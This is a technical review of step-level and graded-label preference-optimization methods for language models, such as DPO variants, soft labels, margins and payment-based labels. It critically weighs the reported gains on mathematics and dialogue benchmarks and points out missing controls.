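In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) object that this method uses only the first wrong step and relies on people or GPT-4 to find it. They instead train a reward model to score each step and use all the scores in the loss. *Step-Controlled DPO* avoids the search for errors by generating rejected solutions that start to go wrong at a chosen step.

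### Finding the step that loses the answer

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) locate the error by measuring how much each step changes the chance of reaching the right answer. This change is the step's advantage. They estimate it by sampling continuations after each step, as in the Monte Carlo scores described earlier. If the model solves the tank problem 70% of the time, always succeeds after 12 − 2 = 10 and never succeeds after 240/10 = 26, then B's two steps have advantages of +0.3 and −1. C's first step has an advantage of −0.7.

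DPO on pairs of next steps that follow the same opening provably has the same best model as a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by its advantage. The proof requires a particular sampling rule, under which better steps are more likely to be the chosen ones.

In most of their experiments, they used a simpler method. For each problem, they took eight wrong solutions, cut each one off at the step where the chance of success was lowest, and paired it with a complete correct solution. The two solutions in a pair may start differently, so training can still lower the probability of correct steps before the error. B's error is in its last calculation, so cutting it off there would hardly change anything.

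They trained DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama 2 7B on GSM8K and MATH problems written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Standard DPO on arbitrary pairs of right and wrong solutions did no better than supervised fine-tuning, even after they tuned β. The per-step version did as well as supervised fine-tuning on eight times as much data. Pairing each right solution with the wrong one that differed most from it also beat standard DPO, but not the per-step version.

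The result is strong evidence that the choice of rejected text matters, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of not penalizing correct steps. *GPO* (2025), which also concentrates training on critical steps, reports scores about 1 to 7 points higher than plain DPO on all seven of its tests.

A solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a bad step. In one of Setlur and colleagues' examples, Betty has half the money for a $100 wallet and receives gifts of $15 and $30. The model correctly finds that Betty needs another $5, but first computes 100 × 2 = 200 for no reason. Rejecting such steps as well reduced errors on MATH at every data size the researchers tried.

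The method depends on accurate estimates of success. If a model usually recovers from a useless step during training, the step looks harmless or even helpful, and training can reinforce it. Setlur and colleagues also tested a path-finding puzzle that required the right first move. Per-step training sharply reduced errors when it started early in supervised fine-tuning, but did nothing once the model had memorized its training examples. By then, continuations from the critical move succeeded on the training puzzles, so that move no longer stood out from the others.

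### Labels on every step

*Step-KTO* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) labels each intermediate step and the final answer as correct or incorrect, instead of using preference pairs. A program checks the answer, and Llama 3.1 70B judges the steps using a reference solution in its prompt. The loss has one part for the whole solution and one for the steps. Each part raises the implicit reward of text labelled correct and lowers that of text labelled incorrect, relative to a baseline that measures how far the model has drifted.

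For B, the whole-solution part pushes down the probability of every step, because the answer is wrong. The step part pushes 12 − 2 = 10 up and 240/10 = 26 down. If both parts have equal settings and weights, their pushes on the subtraction cancel at the start of training, while their pushes on the faulty division add up. Binary labels can therefore avoid penalizing the correct part of an almost-right solution when each label applies to a small enough piece of text.

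Lin and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem and repeated the process over several rounds. Single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, rose from 53.4% to 63.2%. The gain compares favourably with those from most graded losses, but the models and data differ, so a direct comparison is unreliable.

### Corrupting the digits

A developer with correct solutions can also insert errors at known places. *PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2025) took the worked solutions in GSM8K's training set and replaced every digit in a step with a random one, leaving out steps without digits. The prompt is the problem plus the earlier correct steps, the original step is the chosen answer, and the corrupted copy is the rejected one.

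They first fine-tuned Falcon2-11B on the correct steps, then applied DPO. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned | Then DPO on corrupted digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 54.7 | 55.4 | 58.9 |
| AQuA, algebra | 31.5 | 30.7 | 35.0 |
| ARC, science questions | 76.1 | 75.6 | 76.0 |
| Joining the last letters of words | 16.7 | 17.3 | 18.7 |

The GSM8K gain of 3.5 points is large for a method that needs no judge and no new solutions. The AQuA gain is 11 questions out of 254, and the gain in the last row is about seven out of 500, so both are less certain.

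These rejected steps are rarely close to correct. The line 240/10 = 24 has seven digits, and each has a 90% chance of changing. A typical result is 583/71 = 09, and the chance of getting 240/10 = 26 is one in ten million. Lahlou and colleagues argue that the ideal rejected step is almost correct, but their experiment shows that fairly absurd ones can help too. That fits Cai and colleagues' finding that wrong programs with lower probability make better rejected answers. Changing only the result of each calculation would be a better test of training on local errors.

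### Near misses in medical calculation

The largest reported failure of plain DPO on near misses comes from Ming, Zhang and Wu (2026), *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding*. They trained models to read a patient's notes and write a short program that calculates a dose or risk score. After supervised fine-tuning, they collected about 1,500 failed programs and paired each with the correct one. Many failed programs differed from the correct version only in a coefficient, a variable or a coding detail.

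They then compared several kinds of further training for Llama 3 8B.

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 54.4 |
| DPO | 41.4 |
| DPO plus a supervised loss | 46.3 |
| Weighted DPO | 47.7 |
| Weighted DPO plus a supervised loss | 54.2 |
| Weighted DPO plus an adaptive supervised loss | 55.3 |

Plain DPO lost 13 points. On problems that score a patient against a list of criteria, accuracy fell from 25.7% to 5.2%. Displacement is a likely cause, since adding a supervised loss on the correct programs recovered part of the drop. But Ming and colleagues don't report the programs' probabilities, which would be needed to confirm it.

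Their weight for each pair is

w = 1 − |p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the current probabilities of the correct and failed programs. Pairs that the model finds hard to tell apart count most. This is nearly the opposite of a graded loss based on quality, which gives a near miss less weight because its score gap is small. The adaptive supervised loss has weight 1 − w.

As written, the formula makes w fall very quickly as the difference between the programs' log-probabilities grows. At a difference of 2, w is 0.24, and at 5 it is 0.01. Most pairs would then contribute mainly through the supervised loss. The best version beat supervised fine-tuning by only one percentage point, or about ten of the 1,048 test problems, so the study gives little support for DPO on such pairs, with or without weights.

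Ming and colleagues also sorted the errors by hand. After weighted training, the number of programs with minor errors, such as a wrong coefficient, fell from 360 to 312. The number with structural errors, such as missing steps, unnecessary steps or code that would not run, rose from 87 to 144. The total number of faulty programs rose by nine, which is hard to reconcile with the higher accuracy.

### When the error has no location

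Step-level methods need solutions that divide into steps. Lai and colleagues prompted the model to number its steps, and Lin and colleagues required a marker before each one. Long reasoning in free prose has no such boundaries, and a model may make an error and correct it several lines later. The first wrong step may therefore not be the one that led to the wrong answer. Success rates are more reliable here because they stay high after an error that the model usually corrects.

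Producing the labels takes the larger share of the compute. With eight wrong solutions of five steps each and eight continuations per step, one problem requires 320 continuations. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists options that take less compute, including a trained step scorer or an LLM judge, but either can miss the error.

Some wrong solutions have no useful first error. C has one, because its mistaken idea appears in a single line, and Step-DPO could replace 12 + 2 = 14 with 12 − 2 = 10. But if a model tries to prove a theorem by a method that can't work, every line may follow from the one before, so a marker finds no false step to reject. Continuations fail from the first line onwards, which correctly shows that the plan is at fault, but the only remedy is to start again with a different plan. The pair then compares two whole approaches, as in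 ordinary DPO.

*CPL* (2024) argues that methods based on the first error explore too few alternatives. It instead trains on steps of a plan and includes the difference in their estimated advantages in the DPO loss. *SPPD* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) also combines step-level preferences with a margin that varies with estimated value. In both methods, the grade measures how large the difference is, and the step shows where it occurs.

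When an almost correct solution has one clear error, a developer can keep the correct steps before it, sample a correct next step, and train on the correct and incorrect steps as a preference pair. If the probability of the chosen step starts to fall, the developer can add a supervised loss on that step. A score for the whole solution is more useful for something like the failed proof, which has no single step to correct.

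## Whether graded labels helped on dialogue and writing tasks

A fair test of graded labels compares two training runs that differ only in their labels. Both runs need the same preference pairs, starting model and judge. Each loss also needs to be tuned separately over the same number of settings, because the losses have different scales and a β that suits binary DPO can be far too large for a soft label.

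Even then, a gain may not come from the grades. A positive offset strengthens the push on every pair, and a soft label limits every reward gap, whatever the scores are. A developer can check for this with a third run that shuffles the score gaps among the pairs. In the tank problem, A over B might receive the gap of 0.7 and A over C the gap of 0.4. The gaps keep their average and spread but no longer match the solutions. If the shuffled run does as well as the graded one, the gain did not come from the grades. A simpler control gives every pair the same gap.

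The test also needs enough prompts and training runs. A win rate from 100 prompts has a standard error of 5 points, so it takes 400 prompts for 55% to be two standard errors from an even result. More prompts don't reduce the variation between training runs, which the developer can measure only by repeating the training with different random seeds. Ideally, the judge should also not be the model that supplied the scores. Only the graded run learns the size of that model's preferences, so it has a better chance of learning what the judge prefers.

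### Offsets for film reviews, toxicity and summaries

Amini and colleagues tested their offset loss, ODPO, on three writing tasks in 2024. In one, they trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to score reviews for both training and evaluation. They trained models with DPO and ODPO at 14 values of β each, sampled reviews from each model twice, and plotted how positive the reviews were against the KL divergence from the starting model. This handles tuning well because it compares the two losses at equal divergence. A run was on the Pareto frontier if no other run produced more positive reviews without diverging further from the starting model. ODPO accounted for every run on the frontier with 5,000 or 10,000 preference pairs, and for 66% of them with 7,500 pairs.

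The toxicity results were similar. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced the toxicity of GPT-Neo 2.7B's text, while ODPO cut it by almost half. With 10,000 pairs, DPO came closer to ODPO, and ODPO's share of the frontier fell to 57%.

These gains may come mostly from giving near ties little weight. The offset was the logarithm of the difference between the two scores, which is negative when the difference is below 1. Sentiment scores ran from 0 to 2, so two positive reviews scoring 1.95 and 1.90 have an offset of log 0.05 = −3.0. At the start of training, that pair's gradient weight is σ(−3.0) = 0.05, a tenth of the 0.5 it has in DPO. The largest possible offset, log 2 = 0.69, raises the weight only to 0.67. Amini and colleagues also tried the plain difference, which is never negative. It still beat DPO, but it needed a KL divergence of about 1 to reach a reward that the logarithm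 reached at 0.4. Ordinary DPO with the near ties removed would have been a useful control.

For summaries of Reddit posts, the scores were human ratings on a seven-point scale. Amini and colleagues trained GPT-J 6B with the DPO and ODPO losses at β = 0.5 and had GPT-4 compare the results on 100 prompts. ODPO beat DPO in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons at five sampling temperatures, an average of 53.6%. Only the 62% is more than two standard errors from 50%, and one such result out of five is weak evidence that ODPO is better.

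### Soft labels from a larger model

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* contains a broader comparison from the same year. The graded labels were PaLM 2-L's estimates of the probability that one answer was better than the other, and Furuta and colleagues rounded these to get the binary labels. The two kinds of label therefore always agreed on which answer was better. The table shows how often, in per cent, each trained PaLM 2-XS model's answers beat PaLM 2-L's. IPO stands for identity preference optimization.

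| Data | DPO | DPO, soft labels | Geometric averaging | IPO | IPO, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9 | 17.2 | 19.3 | 20.4 | 19.7 |
| Helpful dialogue | 86.2 | 83.3 | 88.9 | 91.1 | 90.2 |
| Harmless dialogue | 75.4 | 75.0 | 77.7 | 80.4 | 81.9 |
| Everyday plans | 83.2 | 76.0 | 85.5 | 56.2 | 55.2 |
| Plans, labels below 0.8 only | 84.8 | 68.6 | 86.9 | 47.6 | 52.4 |
| Plans, mostly weak labels | 82.8 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 58.4 | 56.1 |

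Geometric averaging beat DPO on all six datasets, by 1.5 to 2.7 points. Against GPT-4's answers, the gains ranged from 0.7 points on summaries to 6.2 on plans. But on every dataset except the summaries, geometric averaging used β = 0.3 and DPO used 0.1. Furuta and colleagues compared several values of β on the planning data, and geometric averaging's best result was higher than DPO's. Geometric averaging in effect gives each pair its own β, so the DPO runs in this comparison are close to a control with the same grade for every pair. However, DPO did best at 0.1, the lowest value tried, so a smaller β might have narrowed the difference.

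The soft-label columns are a cleaner test because only the target changed and β stayed the same. Soft labels lowered DPO's win rate on five of the six datasets, by as much as 16 points. For IPO, they helped on two datasets and hurt on four, with an average change of 0.2 points. However, the same β may not be equally well tuned for both kinds of label.

Furuta and colleagues used PaLM 2-L to supply the labels, write the opposing answers and judge the results, so its biases influenced every step. They report significant gains for geometric averaging, but they ran each setting once, so the test covers variation between prompts, not between training runs. Their data also favour grading. Most soft labels in the original summary and dialogue datasets were above 0.95 and hardly differed from binary ones, so they built new pairs with more moderate labels.

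### Soft labels from scores and votes

Kim and colleagues included some of the controls that other 2024 studies lacked. They trained Gemma models on two datasets. The first was UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 pairs of chatbot answers rated from 1 to 10 by GPT-4. The second was 55,000 pairs taken from SHP, a set of Reddit replies scored by upvotes minus downvotes. GPT-4 then rated each model's answers from 1 to 10 on MT-bench, a set of two-turn conversations.

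Soft labels based on the score gap did better than DPO in every comparison. With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, they scored 6.10 against DPO's 6.09 on UltraFeedback and 5.57 against 5.13 on the Reddit data. With Llama 3 8B, they scored 7.58 against 7.41 on UltraFeedback. The controls used the 7-billion-parameter Gemma, which scored 6.84 before preference training.

| Training of Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | Reddit votes |
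|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 7.40 | 6.49 |
| DPO without small gaps, best of three cut-offs | 7.07 | 7.08 |
| Same soft label for every pair | 7.12 | not reported |
| Soft label based on the score gap | 7.53 | 7.23 |

On UltraFeedback, models trained with a constant label of 0.9 or 0.8 scored below DPO, while those trained with labels that varied with the gap scored above it. This suggests that varying the labels matters, not just softening them. On the Reddit data, removing pairs with small gaps recovered about 80% of the gain that graded labels gave over DPO. Votes are a noisy measure of quality, so most of the benefit there probably came from reducing the influence of unreliable pairs.

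The gain of 0.13 on UltraFeedback is too small to trust. Removing only the 6% of pairs with tied scores lowered DPO's result from 7.40 to 6.93, and removing many more pairs then raised it slightly. Ties carry almost no information about which answer is better, so the drop of about half a point probably reflects variation between runs. The comparison also depends on training time. The soft-label model got worse in the first epoch and overtook DPO only by the third, when DPO's reward gaps rose sharply and its MT-bench score fell.

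Kim and colleagues found clearer benefits when they used the trained models to rank answers. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 73.0% to 75.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model. On a subset made up of older preference datasets, calibration error fell from 0.198 to 0.097. But Furuta and colleagues' soft-label results showed that better ranking doesn't guarantee better writing.

### Margins at Meta and NVIDIA

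Meta used graded preferences for Llama 2 in 2023. Annotators rated the answer they preferred as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better or unsure". In the reward model's loss, Meta subtracted a margin (also called an offset) from the reward gap between the two answers. The margin depended on the rating. According to *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), the margin made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially when the two answers differed clearly.

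Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit had shrunk as Meta collected more data. One plausible reason is that a reward model with many examples can learn the strength of a preference from how consistently annotators favour one kind of answer over another. In the toxicity experiment, too, most of ODPO's advantage was at the smaller data sizes. Meta's decision is stronger evidence than most small studies because Meta already had the graded labels and could have used them without spending more. But it concerns reward models, which rank answers rather than write them.

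NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference compared two ways of using graded ratings to train a reward model. One subtracted the strength of the preference as a margin, and the other multiplied the loss by it. According to Chittepu and colleagues, multiplying the loss, which amounts to showing the model strong preferences more often, worked better.

NVIDIA also developed reward-aware preference optimization, which trains the language model's reward gap between two responses towards a multiple of the difference in their reward-model scores. NVIDIA applied it to Nemotron-4 340B in several rounds after a DPO stage. Those rounds started from a better model than the DPO stage did and added more training, so any improvement over the DPO stage is weak evidence that the graded target helped.

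Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025), in *DPL*, also changed several things at once. They sorted UltraFeedback answers by GPT-4's rating into accepted (7 or more), partially accepted (4 to 7) and rejected (below 4). The categories of the two answers determine the weights of three loss terms. One term raises the probability of the chosen answer, one compares the two answers, and one lowers the probability of the rejected answer. If the scores in the tank problem are multiplied by ten, A is accepted, B partially accepted and C rejected, which gives these weights:

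| Pair | Raise chosen | Compare | Lower rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| A over C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

The categories let the loss treat two good answers differently from two bad ones, which isn't possible with a score gap alone. For example, when two accepted answers are about equally good, training only raises the probability of the chosen one. Such cases are common, since about 17% of UltraFeedback pairs have equal ratings. The last row would be a problem for mathematics, because raising the probability of B also makes its wrong answer of 26 more likely.

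Nath and colleagues trained Phi-3 Mini this way and report better results on instruction following and summarization than with four other methods. None of the four combines the same three loss terms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the categories. That would require a control with the same loss but fixed weights, which the study lacks.

### One margin for every pair

If a constant margin, which ignores the scores, also helps, then a gain from a graded margin may not come from the grading. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) tested a constant margin in *RainbowPO* as one of several proposed additions to DPO. They sampled five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt from Llama 3 8B Instruct and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. After tuning β for plain DPO, they added one component at a time and tested each model on AlpacaEval 2.

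The margin didn't help. With GPT-4 as the judge, the length-corrected win rate went from 41.9% to 41.7%, and the uncorrected rate fell from 42.3% to 39.9%. Averaged over both rates and two judges, the margin lowered the win rate by 0.7 points, and larger margins did worse. Length normalization raised the average by 1.8 points, but when Zhao and colleagues added the margin to it, the average fell by 0.5 points. These changes are small compared with the standard errors, which were about 0.8 points for the corrected rate and 1.5 for the uncorrected one.

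Zhao and colleagues group ODPO with methods that use a constant margin, but their experiment doesn't test ODPO's main idea, which is to set a different margin for each pair. They could have done this with the reward model's scores, which they already had. Their result does suggest that requiring more separation for every pair brings little benefit, so a useful graded margin would have to work by treating pairs differently.

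### True margins against none

Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback with six seeds, using no margin, a constant margin of 1, or the true difference between the two ratings. They used the true difference both as an offset and as a weight. All runs had the same β, learning rate and pairs.

They also proposed getting margins without rating scales by asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger. For the tank problem, an annotator might judge that A beats C by more than A beats B. The loss uses the model's current reward gap for A over B as the offset for A over C. Only the stronger preference, A over C, produces an update. To stop the offsets from growing out of control, they capped them at 10 and calculated them with a slowly updated copy of the model.

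In the main experiment, they derived these comparisons from the ratings and then discarded the ratings. They drew the comparisons in two ways. "Random" compares randomly chosen preferences, while "balanced" uses every preference equally often as the stronger one. The table shows the win rate against plain DPO, as judged by a reward model called UltraRM. Ranking accuracy is the share of UltraFeedback test pairs that the implicit reward orders correctly.

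| Margin | Win rate over DPO (%) | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length (%) | Ranking accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.7 | 71.2 |
| Constant, 1 | 54.9 | 11.7 | 71.2 |
| True, as an offset | 61.3 | 12.4 | 71.9 |
| True, as a weight | 53.7 | 11.0 | 72.1 |
| Inferred, random | 62.4 | 14.2 | 71.1 |
| Inferred, balanced | 57.8 | 12.3 | 80.0 |

True offsets beat a constant one by 6.4 points in win rate, well outside the reported intervals of about one point. This is the best evidence that grades can help on dialogue, but the judge, UltraRM, was trained on UltraFeedback, so its scores probably reflect the same preferences as the ratings. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses a different judge, true offsets improved on DPO by only 0.7 points, within the intervals. Khorasani and colleagues' strength-based offsets on HelpSteer3 had little effect on a small model.

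Second, the benefit disappeared with longer training. After two epochs, true offsets had the lowest win rate at 56.1%, compared with 57.6% for the constant margin and 59.5% for true weights, the reverse of the order after one epoch. Ranking accuracy also fell by two to three points for every baseline, so two epochs may have been too many.

Third, the constant margin of 1 probably differed from the average rating difference, so some of the 6.4 points could come from the size of the offsets rather than from matching them to the right pairs. Shuffling the true rating differences across pairs would have settled this.

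With only 5,000 pairs, true offsets raised the corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 7.7% to 10.4%, a larger gain than with the full dataset. This agrees with Meta's experience that grades matter less as data grow. But in comparisons scored by UltraRM, true offsets won 56.9% with 5,000 pairs and 61.3% with the full dataset, so the evidence for this pattern is suggestive at best.

### What the inferred margins show

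Random comparisons gave the best results for writing, including when GPT-4.1 mini's judgments replaced the ratings. In that test, which used 5,000 pairs, the resulting model beat DPO 62.2% of the time. However, Chittepu and colleagues normally used twice as many comparisons as there were pairs, so their method trained on twice as many examples as the baselines. They doubled the baselines' training on the full dataset, which did not close the gap, but they did not repeat this check on the smaller datasets.

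With 7,500 pairs, the amount of training seems to explain much of the advantage of inferred margins over true offsets. Inferred margins had a win rate of 57% with one comparison per pair, below the 60% for true offsets, but 71% with two comparisons and 77% with four. The 17-point advantage the paper claims for small datasets is the difference between 77% and 60%, but the inferred-margin model that reached 77% had trained on four times as many examples.

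Chittepu and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the shuffled control. They added errors to the comparisons, with errors more likely when two preferences had similar strengths and at higher temperatures. If the rating gaps of two preferences differ by two points, the comparison is right with probability σ(2) = 0.88 at a temperature of 1, but only σ(2/16) = 0.53 at 16, which is little better than chance. Yet the win rate over DPO was 56% at a temperature of 1 and 59% at 16.

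Chittepu and colleagues interpret this as robustness to noise. It also suggests that part of the method's advantage doesn't depend on knowing which preference is stronger, and may come from varying the offsets. In a different test, the win rate fell when they reversed labels at random regardless of the difference in strength, which suggests that the grades do matter. The grades probably explain some of the method's lead over DPO, but not all of it.

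### Better ranking, worse writing

The two ways of drawing comparisons traded ranking accuracy against win rate. The balanced version ranked 80.0% of test pairs correctly, nearly nine points more than the random version, but had a lower win rate, 57.8% against 62.4%. Results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B, where the balanced version had a ranking accuracy of 82% and a win rate of 56%, compared with 71% and 63% for the random version.

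The difference comes from how often each pair produces an update. In the balanced version, slight and strong preferences produce equally many updates. With random comparisons, a preference stronger than 70% of the others, for example, is the stronger one in about 70% of its comparisons. Random comparison therefore in effect grades preferences by rank, giving the strongest about twice as many updates as the median one and the weakest almost none.

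Chittepu and colleagues found that the balanced version gained accuracy on weak preferences and lost it on strong ones. Overall accuracy rose because UltraFeedback has many weak preferences. Classifying weak preferences correctly does little to improve the model's own answers, especially if some of the labels are wrong. The advantage didn't carry over fully to RewardBench, where the balanced version scored 76.7% overall and the random version 78.9%.

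They support this explanation with a bound on the error of a linear reward function. The bound grows with the square root of the sum of 1/m² over the training pairs, where m is a pair's margin. A pair with a margin of 0.1 adds as much to the sum as 100 pairs with a margin of 1, so training on many pairs with small margins loosens the bound. A language model's reward isn't linear, so the bound is only a rough guide.

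The trade-off also affects which loss developers should choose. Using true margins as weights gives slightly higher ranking accuracy than using them as offsets, but offsets give a win rate 7.6 points higher. HelpSteer2-Preference's finding that weights work better for reward models may therefore not apply to models that write answers.

### Paying for the better answer

The studies so far took their scores from ratings, votes or other models. Whitfill and Slocum instead had five annotators label 25,000 pairs of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dialogue dataset. The annotators chose the better answer and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the other one, though some labels express the improvement as a multiple of a reference improvement. The payments were hypothetical, but Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence that stated and real payments are usually similar.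 They divided each annotator's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts to put all annotators on a common scale.

The annotators estimated that saying how much better one response was made each judgment 6% to 10% slower. If that is accurate, a budget that covers 25,000 graded labels would cover about 27,000 binary ones, so the extra information adds little to the cost of labeling. The quality of that information is harder to assess because each pair in the training data has a label from only one annotator. On a small set of shared examples, the annotators agreed about 67% of the time.

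The amounts look sensible in extreme cases. One annotator valued a full answer about data structures at 6.34 when the alternative was a spreadsheet error message. Another pair of responses, both adequate explanations of the term "nuclear family", got 0.13.

Whitfill and Slocum trained one model with DPO and another with their squared-error loss on the payments. On held-out pairs, the second model's reward gaps predicted the payments with 56% lower mean squared error than the DPO model's. This shows that the payments contain a learnable signal, but it exaggerates the advantage over binary labels. The second model was trained to minimize this error, while DPO doesn't train reward gaps to match the scale of the payments. If the DPO model's gaps were always twice the payments, they would order every pair correctly by strength and still have a large squared error. Comparing how well each model's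 gaps correlate with the payments would be fairer.

They also argue that the distribution of the payments contradicts the Bradley–Terry model because it is more peaked than a logistic curve. But the model assumes logistic noise in repeated choices about the same pair, and does not predict how the size of the improvement varies between pairs.

### Three tests of the payments

Whitfill and Slocum's most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for an annotator to say which model was better overall. They used each loss to choose a blend of the two models and checked whether it gave more weight to the one the annotator preferred. The payment-based loss did so in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%, a difference of 7.0 percentage points with a standard error of 1.4.

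The two losses chose differently in 48 cases. The payment-based loss was right in 44 of those and DPO in 16. A tie counts as right for both, so these totals imply 12 ties. In the other 36 cases, the payments led to the better model 32 times and the binary labels four times.

This result strongly supports the theoretical argument that developers need to know the size of each improvement to make trade-offs between prompts. But the setting was simple, with one number to train and three prompts to weigh. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several versions in a pilot and expanded the one that looked promising, which tends to inflate the result.

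In the second test, a reward model replaced the annotators. Whitfill and Slocum trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback pairs, giving one run the difference between the reward model's scores and the other, standard DPO, only the sign of that difference. The graded run's gain in average reward was 50% larger than DPO's, and its average reward after 2,000 steps was already higher than DPO's after 14,000. They conclude that graded labels would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many, though these step counts support the claim only down to a seventh as many. The same reward model provided the labels and judged the answers, so the test assumes that the grades are perfectly accurate and that the judge agrees with them.

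The third test used the real payments to train the same Mistral model. The table shows how often each trained model's implicit reward ranked held-out pairs correctly, followed by its win rate on Arena-Hard.

| Measure | DPO (%) | Payments (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| Weighted by payment | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Differences in substance | 44.8 | 47.2 |
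| Differences in style | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8 | 5.9 |

As Whitfill and Slocum predicted, training on payments hardly changed how many pairs the model ranked correctly, but it made the model more accurate on important differences and less accurate on stylistic ones. The evidence is thin, because both models were barely better than chance across all pairs, and the style figures equal 6/9 and 5/9, so they may come from very few examples.

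The results also vary widely with β. At 0.01, DPO ranked 50% of pairs correctly and the payment-based model 65%. At 0.25, both ranked only 34% correctly, worse than guessing. The payment-based model had higher payment-weighted accuracy at all three values of β, but such large swings make any single difference hard to trust.

On Arena-Hard, the score rose from 3.8% to 5.9%, a relative gain of 55% but only 2.1 points. The benchmark has 500 prompts, so if each counts once as a win or a loss, the difference is about 1.5 standard errors. Whitfill and Slocum give no error bars for this test. The two models scored within half a point of each other on TruthfulQA, MMLU and AGIEval, which cover truthfulness, knowledge and exam questions.

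All three tests changed the label and also replaced DPO's logistic loss with a squared error. The new loss alone keeps the reward gaps finite, so some of the benefit could come from it rather than from the payments. Whitfill and Slocum released their dataset, so a developer could easily run the missing controls by training with the same squared error, once with every payment set to the average and once with the payments shuffled among the pairs.

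## Whether graded labels helped on mathematical reasoning

For dialogue, the question was whether people or judges liked the answers better, but for mathematics a developer usually wants the model to solve more problems. It is unclear whether teaching a model to prefer solution B to solution C helps it do that. CU-DPO is the most direct test. Mohsin and colleagues trained seven open models on problems from three collections, repeating the preference training with three random seeds, and tested each model on 150 held-out problems from each collection. The table shows pass@1, in per cent, for DeepSeek-R1 8B.

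| Training | DeepMath | HARDMath2 | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 42.1 | 38.5 |
| Binary DPO | 65.3 | 43.2 | 39.4 |
| Step-DPO | 66.8 | 44.3 | 40.1 |
| CU-DPO, first phase only | 66.1 | 43.7 | 37.8 |
| CU-DPO | 69.8 | 48.7 | 44.2 |
| CU-DPO, then Step-DPO | 71.9 | 51.2 | 46.3 |

CU-DPO beats binary DPO by 4.5 to 5.5 points here, and by 4.5 to 5.6 points across all 21 combinations of model and collection. Binary DPO adds only 0.7 to 1.2 points to the untrained models.

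The gains were smaller on problems from other sources. With CU-DPO, DeepSeek-R1 rose from 69.8% to 72.3% on GSM8K and from 59.5% to 64.8% on MATH-500. On GSM8K, CU-DPO beat binary DPO by only 1.4 points, and a majority vote over eight answers from the untrained model did better than both, at 74.5%, though it took eight times the computation. On U-MATH, the hardest set, four of the seven models got slightly worse. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 4.2% to 3.8%. Mohsin and colleagues suggest that such problems need a new idea, which models don't learn to find from practice at repairing local errors. The losses are at most 0.4 points, so it is safer to say that CU-DPO didn't help these models than that it harmed them.

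They also applied the method to code and to α-NLI, a test in which the model picks the more plausible of two explanations for how one event led to another.

| Method | HumanEval, DeepSeek-R1 | HumanEval, Qwen3 | α-NLI, DeepSeek-R1 | α-NLI, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 74.3 | 71.8 | 78.4 | 76.1 |
| Binary DPO | 76.1 | 73.5 | 80.1 | 77.8 |
| CU-DPO | 79.2 | 77.4 | 83.3 | 80.8 |
| Best of eight samples | 79.8 | 77.1 | 83.9 | 81.6 |

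CU-DPO leads binary DPO by 3.0 to 3.9 points and roughly matches the best of eight samples with an eighth of the compute. HumanEval has 164 problems and the α-NLI test has 150, so each lead is five or six problems.

### Which part of CU-DPO produced the gain

CU-DPO differs from the binary baseline in more than its labels. It uses eight strategy prompts, chooses pairs by score, trains in two phases and adds solutions the model has repaired. The published loss doesn't use the scores, so CU-DPO as written is binary DPO on different data. Its 4.5-point lead on DeepMath therefore reflects a difference in training data and can't be credited to graded labels.

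Mohsin and colleagues' own results are evidence against their claim that choosing the wrong strategy is the main obstacle for these models. After the first phase, which trains only the choice of strategy, DeepSeek-R1 picked the judge's preferred strategy 76% of the time, up from 44%, but its average accuracy on the three collections rose only from 48.3% to 49.2%. Binary DPO reached 49.3%, and its average was higher than the first phase's for all seven models. According to the paper's text, strategy training alone left accuracy below the baseline in 8 of 21 cases, though the table shows 6.

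In another experiment, the untrained DeepSeek-R1 was given the best strategy for each DeepMath problem. This did not improve its accuracy, which was 64.2% without the help and between 58.3% and 64.2% with it, depending on the strategy.

About five of the six points that DeepSeek-R1 gained on average came in the second phase, which introduces the repaired solutions. Repair may help even without a graded loss. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) built pairs for iterative DPO on mathematics by correcting the model's failed attempts and filtering the results with a verifier. Their method matched or beat one that sampled 16 solutions per problem, using about a fifth of the compute. Mohsin and colleagues could have separated the effect of repair from that of the graded loss by training on the same 5,830 pairs with and without the score in the loss.

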